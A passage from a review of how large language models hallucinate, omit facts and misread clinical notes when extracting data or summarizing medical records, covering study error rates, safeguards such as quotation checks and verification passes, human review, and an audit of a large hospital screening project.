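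Gemini found 97.8% of the values in the synthetic passages but only 87.7% of the 6,651 that experts had annotated in 90 real reports. The experts had annotated only fields with a stated value, so Hart and Bergamaschi couldn't count false values in the real reports. They also counted a wrong value as a miss, so the remaining 12.3% includes both omissions and incorrect values.

### Inferences and misread facts

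Many errors that researchers call hallucinations have some basis in the note. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, an LLM was used to identify patients who had been living in a care facility. It made 21 false-positive and two false-negative errors at the University of Maryland Medical System. Six of the false positives concerned patients in retirement or independent living facilities, which the study did not count as care facilities. In three others, the note only recommended a future placement. The only clearly unsupported inferences were three cases in which the note described a patient who needed help with daily activities but did not mention a facility.

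In that study, 35 apparent false positives at a second site, Hopkins, turned out to be errors by the human reviewers.

*Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry* reports much higher hallucination rates for a looser task, in which a model drew short "clues" about patients from interview notes. The Korean study classified 301 of 997 clues (30.2%) as hallucinations because the original text didn't support them. With English translations of the notes, the figure fell to 134 of 1,003 (13.4%). Some clues mentioned a past psychiatric diagnosis when the note described only persistent symptoms, and others added sleep problems for a patient with depression. A few resulted from mistranslation, such as "grandmother" for "mother".

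Whether a plausible inference should count as a hallucination depends on the purpose of the data. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that strict rules wrongly penalize inferences doctors routinely make. This objection is reasonable when the output is a note for another doctor, who can judge the inference, but weaker when it is for a registry that records only what the note states. i2b2 used that same standard for its textual judgments.

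Invented details of real treatments are easier to classify. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which extracted events from mental health notes, models added "twice daily" to drugs that had no dosing schedule in the note. The invented apixaban dose is the same kind of error.

Some studies also count misread facts as hallucinations. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23–25% on reports of thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from a blood vessel in the brain. About 45% of the errors were about which side the affected vessel was on, and 31% were about which vessel doctors had reopened. These reports normally state both facts, so many of the errors were probably misreadings. *ExtractBench* counts a wrong value for a stated fact as neither a hallucination nor an omission.

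Whether a missing fact counts as an omission can also depend on interpretation. *Infherno* (2025) used LLMs to convert notes into FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records. The LLMs invented very little, but the share of facts they found varied widely on n2c2 notes. They often missed drugs that appeared outside the discharge medication section. The patient may have since stopped taking a drug mentioned earlier in the note, so some of these omissions could be reasonable under a different annotation rule.

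### Unsupported statements in written summaries

Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025), in *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, had open models write short summaries for patients from 100 MIMIC-IV discharge reports, rather than fill in fields as the title might suggest. GPT-4 picked three admission reasons, three hospital events and three follow-up actions from each report, then judged how many the summary covered. The highest coverage was 83% for admission reasons, 70% for hospital events and 55% for follow-up actions.

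The table gives the number of hallucinations in 100 summaries by each model. The last column is the total of the two kinds of error, adjusted for the average length of the summaries.

| Model | Unsupported facts | Contradicted facts | Average length (characters) | Errors per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3 | 150 | 111 | 1,695 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 46 | 102 | 1,010 | 1.5 |
| MistralLite | 86 | 43 | 1,400 | 0.9 |
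| Qwen2.5 | 92 | 30 | 778 | 1.6 |
| LLaVA | 85 | 37 | 993 | 1.2 |
| LLaMA3.1 | 85 | 27 | 674 | 1.7 |
| Gemma2 | 75 | 25 | 621 | 1.6 |

Phi3 and Gemma2 made errors at about the same rate per character. Phi3 made by far the most errors in total and Gemma2 the fewest, but Phi3 wrote almost three times as much text, well over the 1,000-character limit in the prompt. The effect of length is large, though the exact counts may be unreliable because the paper doesn't explain who identified the hallucinations.

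A model can also avoid hallucinations by including less. In *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, GPT-4's summaries of Irish intensive care records contained four minor hallucinations. Summaries by ChatGPT and Llama 2 contained none but left out more.

#### Summaries written by doctors

Doctors' summaries contain unsupported statements too. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024), two senior medical students checked 100 doctor-written and 100 generated patient summaries against the section of the record describing the hospital stay. They found 286 unsupported or wrong statements in the doctors' summaries and 114 in the generated ones.

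This result doesn't show that doctors invent more than LLMs do, because the doctors had met the patients and could draw on the whole record, while the students checked the doctors' statements against only one section of it. Only 15 of the 286 statements contradicted that section. The researchers acknowledge that their method probably overstated the doctors' errors.

The five set-ups that generated summaries averaged between 0.40 and 2.60 errors per summary. GPT-4 without worked examples made nine errors in 20 summaries, an average of 0.45. Eight were unsupported words and one was an unsupported medical condition. GPT-4 also omitted an average of 0.82 key facts per summary, more than it added. The two trained student annotators often disagreed about what counted as an error. Only 59% of the errors in the final count for the generated summaries had been marked independently by both students.

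*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records written by physicians and by newer models for patients with acute poisoning. Fabrications were about equally common in records by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (0.24 per record), DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (0.26) and physicians (0.28). The models did worse on omissions, with 1.45 per record for GPT-5.1 and 1.62 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, more than twice the physicians' 0.68.

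#### Emergency department summaries

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) reports on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summaries of notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Two emergency medicine residents reviewed each summary. They counted an error as a hallucination only if the correct value did not appear in the original note, and as an inaccuracy if the summary misstated or contradicted the note.

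| Summaries containing at least one | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| Omission | 47% | 50% |
| Inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |

GPT-4's most common type of hallucination, with 15 cases, was filling in passages that the hospital had redacted before the study to remove identifying details, for example with "headache". Another 11 hallucinations were follow-up appointments that nobody had arranged, and seven were standard warnings about when to return to hospital. Such advice was often suitable for the patient, but it wasn't in the note.

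When redacted passages, follow-up instructions and return warnings were excluded, the share of error-free GPT-4 summaries rose from 33% to 47%. The 42% hallucination rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often GPT-4 would invent a diagnosis when summarizing an intact note. It does show that GPT-4 often filled gaps in the text despite being told not to add information.

### Converting between sentences and documents

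Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) reported the lowest hallucination rate in the published range, 1.47% of sentences, in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They work at Tortus AI and tested their own system for producing clinical documents. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences across 18 experimental configurations and found hallucinations in about 191 sentences. They judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. The omission rate was 3.45%.

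Asgari and colleagues measured the share of sentences with a hallucination, while Williams and colleagues measured the share of whole summaries. If every sentence has the same chance of containing a hallucination and the errors are independent, one rate can be converted to the other:

- Share of documents with at least one hallucination = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the rate per sentence and n is the number of sentences. For p = 0.0147 and n = 30, the result is 1 − 0.9853^30 = 0.36, so about 36% of 30-sentence summaries would contain at least one hallucination. The share rises quickly with length:

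| Sentences in the summary | At least one hallucination | At least one serious hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 6% |
| 30 | 36% | 18% |
| 100 | 77% | 48% |

The same formula can convert a document rate into a sentence rate. GPT-4's emergency summaries had a median length of 235 words, or about 16 sentences if each had 15 words. A document rate of 42% then corresponds to a sentence rate of 1 − 0.58^(1/16), or about 3.3%. This is a little more than twice the 1.47% sentence rate, whereas the original figures of 42% and 1.47% differ by a factor of 29. Differences in source documents, models and definitions could account for the remaining gap.

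Errors may not be independent. If they cluster in a few difficult notes, fewer documents will contain one than the formula predicts. The results of Williams and colleagues, who list 48 hallucinations by GPT-4, show little sign of this. Scattering 48 errors at random over 100 summaries would leave about 38 with at least one, close to the 42 they observed.

Researchers can also measure errors as a share of tokens. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) reused the summaries that Hegselmann and colleagues had annotated. Unsupported passages made up 2.05% of the tokens in the generated summaries, which averaged 1.14 such passages each. The low percentage of tokens does not mean that most summaries were free of errors.

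The same calculation applies to extraction, with fields that should be blank in place of sentences. Suppose a note contains no information for 20 fields of a registry form. At the specificities Hart and Bergamaschi measured on synthetic text, the best model would enter at least one false value in about 10% of such forms (1 − 0.995^20), and the worst in about 56% (1 − 0.96^20).

### False diagnoses, wrong doses and omitted allergies

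Few researchers have assessed how much harm the errors they counted could cause. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

Williams and colleagues had an emergency physician rate the potential harm of every GPT-4 error from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was only 0.57. Multiplying the number of errors of each type by their average score gives a rough idea of which type contributed most:

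| Type of error | Number | Average harm score | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 | 0.67 | 61% |
| Hallucination | 48 | 0.42 | 29% |
| Inaccuracy | 10 | 0.70 | 10% |

This is crude because it treats six errors scored 1 as equivalent to one error scored 6, but it suggests that counting only hallucinations would miss most of the potential harm in these summaries.

The most dangerous error was a false diagnosis. GPT-4 filled in redacted text by writing that the patient had vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", when the actual diagnosis was migraine. The physician scored this error 6, for potentially severe permanent harm. A false history of stroke could lead to unnecessary treatment, and doctors could copy it into later notes.

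A small Japanese study also found that invented facts were often serious. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations, six of them fabrications. Five of those six could have affected diagnosis or treatment, compared with five of the 12 errors of context. Hallucinations had a lower average score in the San Francisco study, probably because many were routine follow-up advice.

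Neither study gives a harm score for a wrong dose, but in an example from Hegselmann and colleagues, a Llama model generated an instruction to increase metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1,000 mg twice a day, although the source's only information about the drug was that the patient took it. The danger of such an error depends on the drug, the size of the mistake and whether anyone checks it against the prescription. An invented apixaban dose of "5 mg twice daily" would be correct for many patients, so it would be easy to overlook in a patient who should take half as much.

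GPT-4 omitted allergies from two of the emergency summaries. Neither omission was among the three errors that the physician rated 4 or above. An omitted allergy does no harm if the patient never receives the drug or if the allergy is recorded elsewhere, but it can be fatal if a doctor relies on the summary and prescribes the drug. The risk is greater if software converts an empty allergy field into "no known allergies", because a doctor may then see no reason to ask.

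## Experiments on prompts, answer options and safeguards

Counting an extractor's errors rarely shows how to reduce them, so researchers change one part of the system at a time, such as the wording of the prompt, the permitted answers or a checking step, and compare the results.

### Three prompts and two models

Murin compared the prose, quotation-first and questionnaire prompts on the same MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. Seventeen fields, each answered yes, no or not documented, covered events (such as shock), social circumstances (such as financial hardship) and plans (such as a referral to cardiac rehabilitation). Another field recorded the main reason for admission, chosen from 47 categories.

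Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, processed the same 1,500 summaries with each prompt. Murin set both models to avoid random choices between tokens, so differences in the answers should come from the prompt or the model. The table gives the median kappa between pairs of prompts across the fields.

| Answers compared | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, no or not documented | 0.69 | 0.68 |
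| Yes or anything else | 0.81 | 0.91 |

For the second row, Murin merged "no" with "not documented" in the existing answers and did not run the models again.

In a larger sample of 6,500 summaries, the smaller model's answers differed between prompts 24,523 times. Of these disagreements, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", 29.4% were between "yes" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". Merging "no" and "not documented" left 7,688 disagreements. If the total counts each pair of prompts separately, the answers differed in about 7% of comparisons before merging and 2% after.

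Merging two answers always removes the disagreements between them, so the higher kappa doesn't mean that extraction improved. The useful finding is that some of the disagreements were between "no" and "not documented". For the invented note, which doesn't mention diabetes, one prompt might produce "not documented" and another "no". A researcher looking for patients with diabetes would leave this patient out either way, but a researcher counting patients whose doctors had ruled out diabetes could get very different totals from the two prompts.

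The larger model, GPT-5.4, was no more consistent in making this distinction. For acute kidney injury, its agreement between prompts was about 40 points of kappa lower than the smaller model's, but 6 points higher once "no" and "not documented" were merged. Its answers must therefore have differed mainly over which of these two options to use when there was no kidney injury. One passage of the paper attributes this pattern to the smaller model, but the figures fit the larger one.

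Prompts written independently, for example by two hospitals, would probably agree less than these figures suggest, because they would not be adjusted to match each other. Before the main comparison, Murin used an automated procedure to rewrite the questionnaire prompt where its answers differed from those of the other two prompts. For example, the questionnaire prompt had produced "no" for cognitive impairment where the others produced "not documented". The rewriting reduced the targeted disagreements on 150 summaries from 547 to 75.

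### A new model and the main reason for admission

Changing the model affected the main reason for admission much more than changing the prompt did:

| What changed | Summaries with a different main reason |
|---|---|
| Prompt, with GPT-5.4 | 11–12% |
| Prompt, with GPT-5.4 nano | 26–32% |
| Model, with the same prompt | 46–48% |

Many of these changes may not be contradictions. Catch-all categories such as "other" made up 44% of the admission reasons the smaller model assigned, compared with 26% for GPT-5.4. When one model returns "other" and the second returns a specific category, the comparison counts a change even though both answers could be defended. A hospital that switched models halfway through a project might still see a large apparent shift in why patients were admitted when only the software had changed. Murin recommends fixing the model version and repeating the comparisons before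 any switch.

The choice of model also mattered more than the choice of prompt on the 17 fields with three answer options. With the same prompt, the median kappa between the two models was only 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the prompt. Merging "no" with "not documented" raised the median kappa to about 0.7.

All these figures measure consistency, not accuracy, because nobody labelled the summaries for the study. If every prompt led both models to infer atrial fibrillation from apixaban in the invented note, agreement would be perfect but every answer would be wrong by the textual standard. A low kappa between the models also doesn't show which one was right.

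Billing codes provide a partial outside check on the models' answers. For acute kidney injury, kappa between the answers and the codes was 0.77 to 0.78. In 103 of the 6,500 summaries, all three prompts produced a kidney injury that was missing from the codes, and in another 150 the codes included one that no prompt produced. Because the codes are also incomplete, these disagreements don't show how many of the extracted values were wrong.

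### Quoting the supporting passage

A common safeguard is to require the model to give a quotation with each value and have software search the note for that quotation. Constrained decoding can force the model to fill in the quotation field, but it doesn't ensure that the quotation is genuine, so the search is still needed. The table shows how this check handles five possible errors in the invented note.

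| Extracted value | Quotation returned | Found in the note? | Why the value is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes: yes | "Known type 2 diabetes" | No | The model made up the finding |
| Atrial fibrillation: yes | "Discharged on apixaban" | Yes | The drug has other uses |
| Pulmonary embolism: yes | "evidence of pulmonary embolism" | Yes | The quotation leaves out "No" |
| Myocardial infarction in the patient: yes | "had a myocardial infarction at 52" | Yes | The quotation leaves out "Father" |
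| Bradycardia: not documented | None | Nothing to search for | The model missed the finding |

The search catches only the diabetes error. The embolism is the most troubling case because the quotation matches the note word for word but means the opposite of what the doctor wrote. Requiring quotations to include the whole sentence would make that error and the one about the father's heart attack easier to see, but it wouldn't help with the atrial fibrillation.

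#### Finding the evidence before answering

The stroke study by Lanz and colleagues avoided invented quotations by having an encoder select passages from the summary before an LLM answered. The encoder read the text in overlapping chunks of 256 tokens. It marked the most likely supporting passage, hid it, and searched again until "no evidence" became the most likely result. An 8-billion-parameter LLM then received the question, the permitted answers and the selected passages, but not the rest of the summary.

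The researchers compared this pipeline with gpt-oss-120b, which received the whole summary and no training for the task. They also gave the pipeline's LLM the passages that clinicians had marked, to measure its accuracy with correct evidence. The table shows accuracy averaged over five languages, with 60 test summaries in each.

| Questions | gpt-oss-120b, whole summary | Pipeline | Pipeline's LLM with correct evidence |
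|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| With supporting text | 75.3% | 77.2% | 93.7% |
| Without supporting text | 81.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% |

Nearly all of the pipeline's lead came from questions whose answers weren't in the summary. For many of these, the pipeline had learned clinicians' usual default values from its training data. When the answer was in the summary, the pipeline led by only two points, and on Polish summaries it was almost eight points worse than gpt-oss-120b. The comparison therefore gives little evidence that finding quotations first makes extraction more accurate.

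The last column shows that the encoder limits the pipeline. The LLM was right 93.7% of the time when it had the correct passages, so most errors on answerable questions began with the encoder, which found exactly the right text for only about 45% of those questions. When the encoder misses a passage, the LLM doesn't receive it and may fall back on a default such as "no". The clearest benefit of the quotations is that a reviewer can check an answer without searching the whole summary. In preliminary internal measurements by Lanz and colleagues, the system reduced clinicians' annotation effort by about 25%.

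#### Quotations that support only part of a claim

Current models usually copy accurately when asked to quote, but they often quote too little. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 provided a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but an LLM judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 provided genuine quotations at a similar rate, and they fully supported 75.6% of its claims.

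Most of the claims without full support had partial support. The quotations supported at least part of 97.7% of Claude's claims, and the share with full support rose to 85.1% when the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations. In the invented note, "Metoprolol stopped" would only partly support the claim that doctors stopped metoprolol because of bradycardia. The claim is right, but a reviewer would have to go back to the note to confirm the reason.

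Quotations may work better for extraction than for guideline answers, because an extracted field usually holds one detail, whereas a guideline answer combines several in a sentence. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a clinician checked ten facts that a system had extracted from medical consultations and judged that the quotation supported the fact in every case. This result makes a support rate below about 70% unlikely, but the sample is too small to distinguish 90% from 100%.

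### A second pass to verify the answers

Since a text search doesn't account for meaning, some systems use an LLM to check the extracted values against the note. In chain-of-verification prompting, the model extracts the values, writes questions to test them, rereads the note to answer those questions, and corrects its output.

*Understanding Tradeoffs in Clinical Text Extraction* tested having a model check its own answers on MIMIC-IV summaries, using reference labels from the hospital's coding tables. Checking brought no consistent improvement for GPT-4o-mini and a modest one for Qwen 2.5, a smaller open model. The benefit may be limited because a model that infers atrial fibrillation from apixaban when answering may well accept the same inference when checking.

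A more elaborate system gave better results. In *VERGE*, Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026) looked for six possible symptoms of bowel cancer, and a family history of the disease, in 578 notes from a Dallas health system. Most of the notes were much shorter than a discharge summary. A clinician had labelled each finding as present or absent, giving 4,033 labels to check the system against, of which 702 were positive.

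Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) first answered yes or no for each finding and quoted its evidence. Software checked whether the quotation occurred in the note, allowing for small differences in wording. The LLM then judged whether the passage affirmed that finding, for this patient, at the right time. For each "no", the system searched the note for words that might contradict it. If a check failed, the LLM proposed a correction and the system checked again, for up to five rounds.

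| | Before checking | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.764 | 0.849 |
| Recall | 0.705 | 0.702 |
| False positives (calculated from the scores) | About 153 | About 88 |
| Missed findings (calculated from the scores) | About 207 | About 209 |

The improvement in precision is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.057 to 0.112). But the checks did not reduce the number of missed findings, and they introduced some errors. Of the 133 labels that changed between the first and final answers, 98 became correct and 35 became wrong. Almost half of the corrections involved rectal pain, which the LLM had reported far too often, so a system that starts with fewer false positives might gain less.

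A rule-based program using ConText had a precision of 0.846, almost the same as the full system's, but its recall was only 0.613. The LLM's main advantage over rules was therefore its higher recall, while the checking steps raised its precision to the rules' level.

#### Real quotations used for the wrong finding

In one case, the LLM recorded abdominal pain and quoted a passage about bright red blood after a hard bowel movement. The quotation was genuine but described rectal bleeding. The second check detected the mismatch and changed the answer to "no", which agreed with the clinician's label.

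Mismatches like this were much more common than invented quotations. Of the 367 answers that failed a check at first, 222 had a quotation that the LLM judged not to support the finding, while only eight had a quotation that the software classed as absent from the note. These answers were flagged but not confirmed as errors, and the system kept its original answer in 226 of the 367 cases. Still, the size of the gap suggests that searching the note for the quotation would miss most of the false positives.

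False alarms are a problem for other verifiers too. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports that only 44.7% to 50.6% of the problems a verifier flagged were real hallucinations, although after correction only 1.7% of answers contained genuine errors. In extraction, a system that accepts every flag could replace correct values with wrong ones, as happened with some of the 35 damaged labels in the Dallas notes.

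Hooman and colleagues had their system refer unresolved answers to a person, which it did for 61 of the 4,033 answers (1.5%). Reviewers would have little work, but the final output contained about 297 errors. Even if all 61 referred answers were wrong, the system would have passed on about 236 errors without a warning.

### Allowing the extractor to leave a field unanswered

Forms that require an answer lead many models to make one up. Murin's results show that adding a "not documented" option doesn't ensure that a model uses it correctly. In a separate field for mental status, the questionnaire prompt often produced "intact" where the prompt that first asked for quotations produced "not documented". The questionnaire seems to have encouraged the model to treat a missing assessment as a normal result.

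Lanz and colleagues let their LLM answer "I don't know" when the registry form permitted an empty answer. Their pipeline was highly accurate on questions without supporting text, but training on default values probably contributed much of that accuracy, so it can't be credited to the "I don't know" option. Neither study ran the same model with and without the option, so the size of its effect on clinical notes remains unclear.

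Murin suggests using a separate field to ask whether something is documented. For the invented note, the schema could first ask whether the summary mentions diabetes and request a yes or no only if it does. The model would then make two simpler choices instead of one three-way choice. The proposal is sensible, but Murin didn't test it.

Researchers should also check how often a model leaves a field empty when the note contains the answer. An extractor that returned "not documented" for everything would miss every real diagnosis, even though it never invented one. Reporting both the false-value rate and recall shows this trade-off.

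### Agreement between several models

Another safeguard is to run two or more models and send any field on which they differ to a reviewer. How well this works depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each get 50 of 1,000 yes/no fields wrong:

| | Fields sent to a reviewer | Errors both models share |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | About 95 | 2 or 3 |
| The models share 30 of their errors | 40 | 30 |

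In the second case the reviewer has less work, but more than ten times as many errors get through. Models trained on similar text may well make the same errors, including inferring atrial fibrillation from apixaban.

There is little direct evidence for this safeguard in extraction. Murin's two models came from the same developer but still gave different main reasons for admission in almost half of the summaries, and a reviewer would have to settle each of these. On the three-way fields, many of the differences would be between "no" and "not documented". A hospital that needs to know only which patients have a condition could ignore those differences to reduce the reviewer's workload.

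Murin also combined the answers from different prompts with billing codes and keyword searches, using a statistical model that estimates each source's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. This produces a more stable answer than a single prompt. But if several prompts run on one model repeat the same mistake, the method can overestimate their reliability because they agree. Sources that make different mistakes are more useful, which also supports pairing an LLM with rules, as in the rules-first hybrid for CT reports.

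Checking with a second LLM has a similar limitation. In the cardiology study, two verifiers agreed with a kappa of only 0.505, so the errors a system caught depended considerably on its verifier.

### Uncertainty estimates from inside the model

The probabilities that an LLM assigns to tokens might seem an easy way to flag the answers it was unsure of. For a yes/no answer, a common measure is entropy:

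- Entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the probability of "yes". Entropy is 1 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely and close to 0 when one is far more likely than the other. If the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to atrial fibrillation in the invented note, the entropy is only 0.29, so a system that flags high entropy would probably not flag the unsupported diagnosis.

Hooman and colleagues tested whether entropy could help find missed symptoms. They flagged 571 negative answers with high entropy, and 53 of them (9.3%) were missed findings. Judging from the scores, about 6% of all negative answers were missed findings, so flagged answers were only slightly more likely to be wrong than negative answers overall. The flagging also failed to catch about three-quarters of the missed findings. When the system reviewed the flagged answers, it recovered five of the 53 and added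 35 false positives. Many of the high-entropy answers came from ambiguous notes, for example because a symptom mentioned early in the visit had gone by the end.

#### Comparing probabilities with and without the source

Xiao and colleagues used more information from inside the model, though they tested their method on written summaries and not on extracted fields. An LLM processes a finished summary twice, once with the source record and once without it. At each position, software measures how probable the next token was in both cases:

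- Change = log(probability with the source) − log(probability without the source)

A large positive change suggests that the source supports the token. The example below uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms to show how this could apply to the invented note.

| Text in the output | Probability with the note | Probability without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bradycardia" | 0.40 | 0.01 | 3.7 |
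| "5 mg" after "apixaban" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| "atrial fibrillation" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.4 |

The model would predict the dose after "apixaban" whatever the note contained, so the dose gets a score of zero, which is a useful warning. An unsupported inference of atrial fibrillation is harder to detect, because the word "apixaban" in the note makes the diagnosis more probable without establishing it, and the inference could therefore appear to have some support.

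The full method combines this measure with hundreds of others, including how much attention the model gives to the source. A classifier trained on human labels then scores each token. Xiao and colleagues tested the method on the summaries by doctors and LLMs that Hegselmann and colleagues had annotated. Xiao and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all cut-offs for flagging a token.

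| Summaries | Unsupported tokens | Best existing method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by doctors | 7.3% | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Written by LLMs | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Flagging tokens at random would score about 0.07 on the first set and 0.02 on the second, so the new method is far better than chance. On LLM-written summaries, which are closer to extracted data, it scores 0.29, so most flags would still be false alarms at many cut-offs. The method might help a reviewer decide where to look first, but it is too unreliable for deleting values automatically.

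The method also needs labelled examples and access to the model's internal calculations. A hospital can get that access with a model it runs itself, but generally not with one on a provider's servers. Existing methods that prompt a model repeatedly and measure how much its answers vary don't need this access. However, an adapted version of one of them, semantic entropy, scored close to chance on the doctors' summaries in this test.

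### Review by a person

Most of these safeguards leave some errors for a human reviewer to catch. A randomized trial in a children's emergency department gives unusually direct evidence of which errors reviewers notice. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes the trial, which the researchers posted on the medical preprint site medRxiv in October 2026. They assigned 153 children's discharges either to the usual templates or to drafts by an open LLM running at the hospital. The analysis covered 117 cases, including 58 with LLM drafts.

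Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them, but they were much better at correcting some errors than others:

| Error in the draft | Corrected | Left in the final document |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 18 of 22 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 6 of 22 (27%) | 16 |

With only 22 errors of each kind, the true rates could be from about 60% to 95% for additions and from 11% to 50% for abbreviations. The ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably real. A doctor who has just seen the child is likely to notice an invented symptom, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation appears where the doctor expects to see something and may look plausible. For example, "PE" can mean "physical examination" or "pulmonary embolism". The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential.

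These results come from drafting, so they don't apply directly to extraction. A registry reviewer usually hasn't met the patient, so invented findings may be harder to notice than they were for these doctors. But a reviewer who sees each value beside its quotation might catch a wrong expansion more easily. Neither possibility has much evidence.

Human checking can be very effective in the right conditions. *For the record*, a review of speech technology for clinical notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked speech-recognition notes. Those errors are often misheard words, which may be easier to notice than a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

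Editing can also make a document less complete. JUCM describes a Korean study in which six emergency physicians worked on discharge notes for 50 cases. The LLM's unedited drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.23 for the notes the physicians edited and 4.03 for notes written without an LLM. The drop after editing is small, but it suggests that the physicians sometimes removed useful details.

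Careful checking takes time, which limits how much a hospital saves. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a trial with 17 eye doctors in Kyoto, editing an LLM's draft took an estimated 59 seconds less per discharge summary than writing one from a template. The 95% confidence interval ran from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower, so the trial doesn't establish that editing was faster.

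Yesil argues that counting a doctor's edits can't show whether review is working, because the count doesn't include the errors the doctor missed. A hospital could instead sample approved records and compare both the original output and the approved version with the note, to see how many errors the extractor made and how many the reviewer left in.

Such a check should include fields that the extractor left empty. When people checked the data that Schwethelm and colleagues had extracted from discharge summaries, the most common errors were omissions (231 cases), followed by wrong details attached to a finding (157). *For the record* notes that reviewers find omissions particularly hard to spot, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports the same weakness in LLMs that check clinical notes. Someone generally has to read the summary to find out whether an empty field is correct, and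 extraction was supposed to save that work.

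## Extraction in use and the effect of remaining errors

Hospitals and researchers now use LLMs on far more records than anyone could check by hand. In November 2026, for example, the US health system Fairview chose software from Layer Health to fill in its stroke, cancer and cardiology registries. *Fairview Health Services Selects Layer Health to Automate Enterprise Clinical Registry Abstraction* (Pennic, 2026) puts the time saved at more than 70%, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy. Evidence about accuracy in use comes mostly from small audits, automated error detectors and users' ratings.

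### An audit of 100 summaries out of 210,761

Researchers at University Hospital Basel wanted to establish the normal size of the brain's ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces that widen when brain tissue shrinks. They first had to exclude patients with dementia or other brain disease, so they used a German-tuned version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters to screen 210,761 clinical summaries from the patients' records (Vishwanathan, Wasserthal and colleagues, 2026, *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation*).

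A short first prompt picked out 17,932 summaries for a closer look. A more specific second prompt found a reason for exclusion in 7,037 of those, and the researchers excluded 1,637 patients as a result. A radiology resident then checked 100 summaries, chosen to cover each possible outcome:

| LLM's decision | All summaries | Checked | Resident agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative at the first prompt | 192,829 | 25 | 23 |
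| Negative at the second prompt | 10,895 | 25 | 25 |
| Positive | 7,037 | 50 | 43 |

The resident agreed with the LLM on 91 of the 100 summaries. The LLM had flagged 43 of the 45 summaries in which the resident found a reason for exclusion, which the paper reports as a sensitivity of 0.96.

That sensitivity describes the 100 checked summaries, not the full set. Positive summaries made up half of the sample but only 3% of the total, while first-prompt negatives made up a quarter of the sample and 91% of the total. Each first-prompt negative that the resident read therefore represents about 7,700 summaries, and each positive represents about 140. Scaling the results up accordingly gives a very different answer:

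- Relevant summaries flagged = 43/50 × 7,037 = about 6,050
- Relevant summaries missed = 2/25 × 192,829 = about 15,430
- Sensitivity = 6,050 / (6,050 + 15,430) = 0.28

Overall agreement barely changes, rising from 91% to 92%, so it gives no hint of the problem.

The figure of 0.28 is very uncertain because it depends on two misses in 25 summaries. The true miss rate in that group could be from about 1% to 26%, which would put sensitivity anywhere from roughly 0.76 down to 0.11. Even 0.76 is well below 0.96.

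Missed summaries probably did less harm than would be expected from these numbers, because the researchers excluded a patient if even one summary was flagged. Patients had about 45 summaries each on average, so the LLM could overlook dementia in several and still catch it in another. The same rule made false positives more harmful, since one wrong flag could exclude someone without dementia. The audit suggests that about 1,000 of the 7,037 flags were wrong.

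Losing healthy patients mainly shrinks the study's sample, but keeping patients with dementia could make enlarged ventricles look normal. The researchers could have measured that risk by reading the full records of a random sample of the patients they kept.

They did use random sampling to check another step, in which the same LLM screened head CT reports for five kinds of abnormality. Its accuracy on 471 reports ranged from 0.966 to 0.992, so these figures are reasonable estimates of its accuracy on the 9,622 reports it screened.

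### Conditions missing from the hospital's codes

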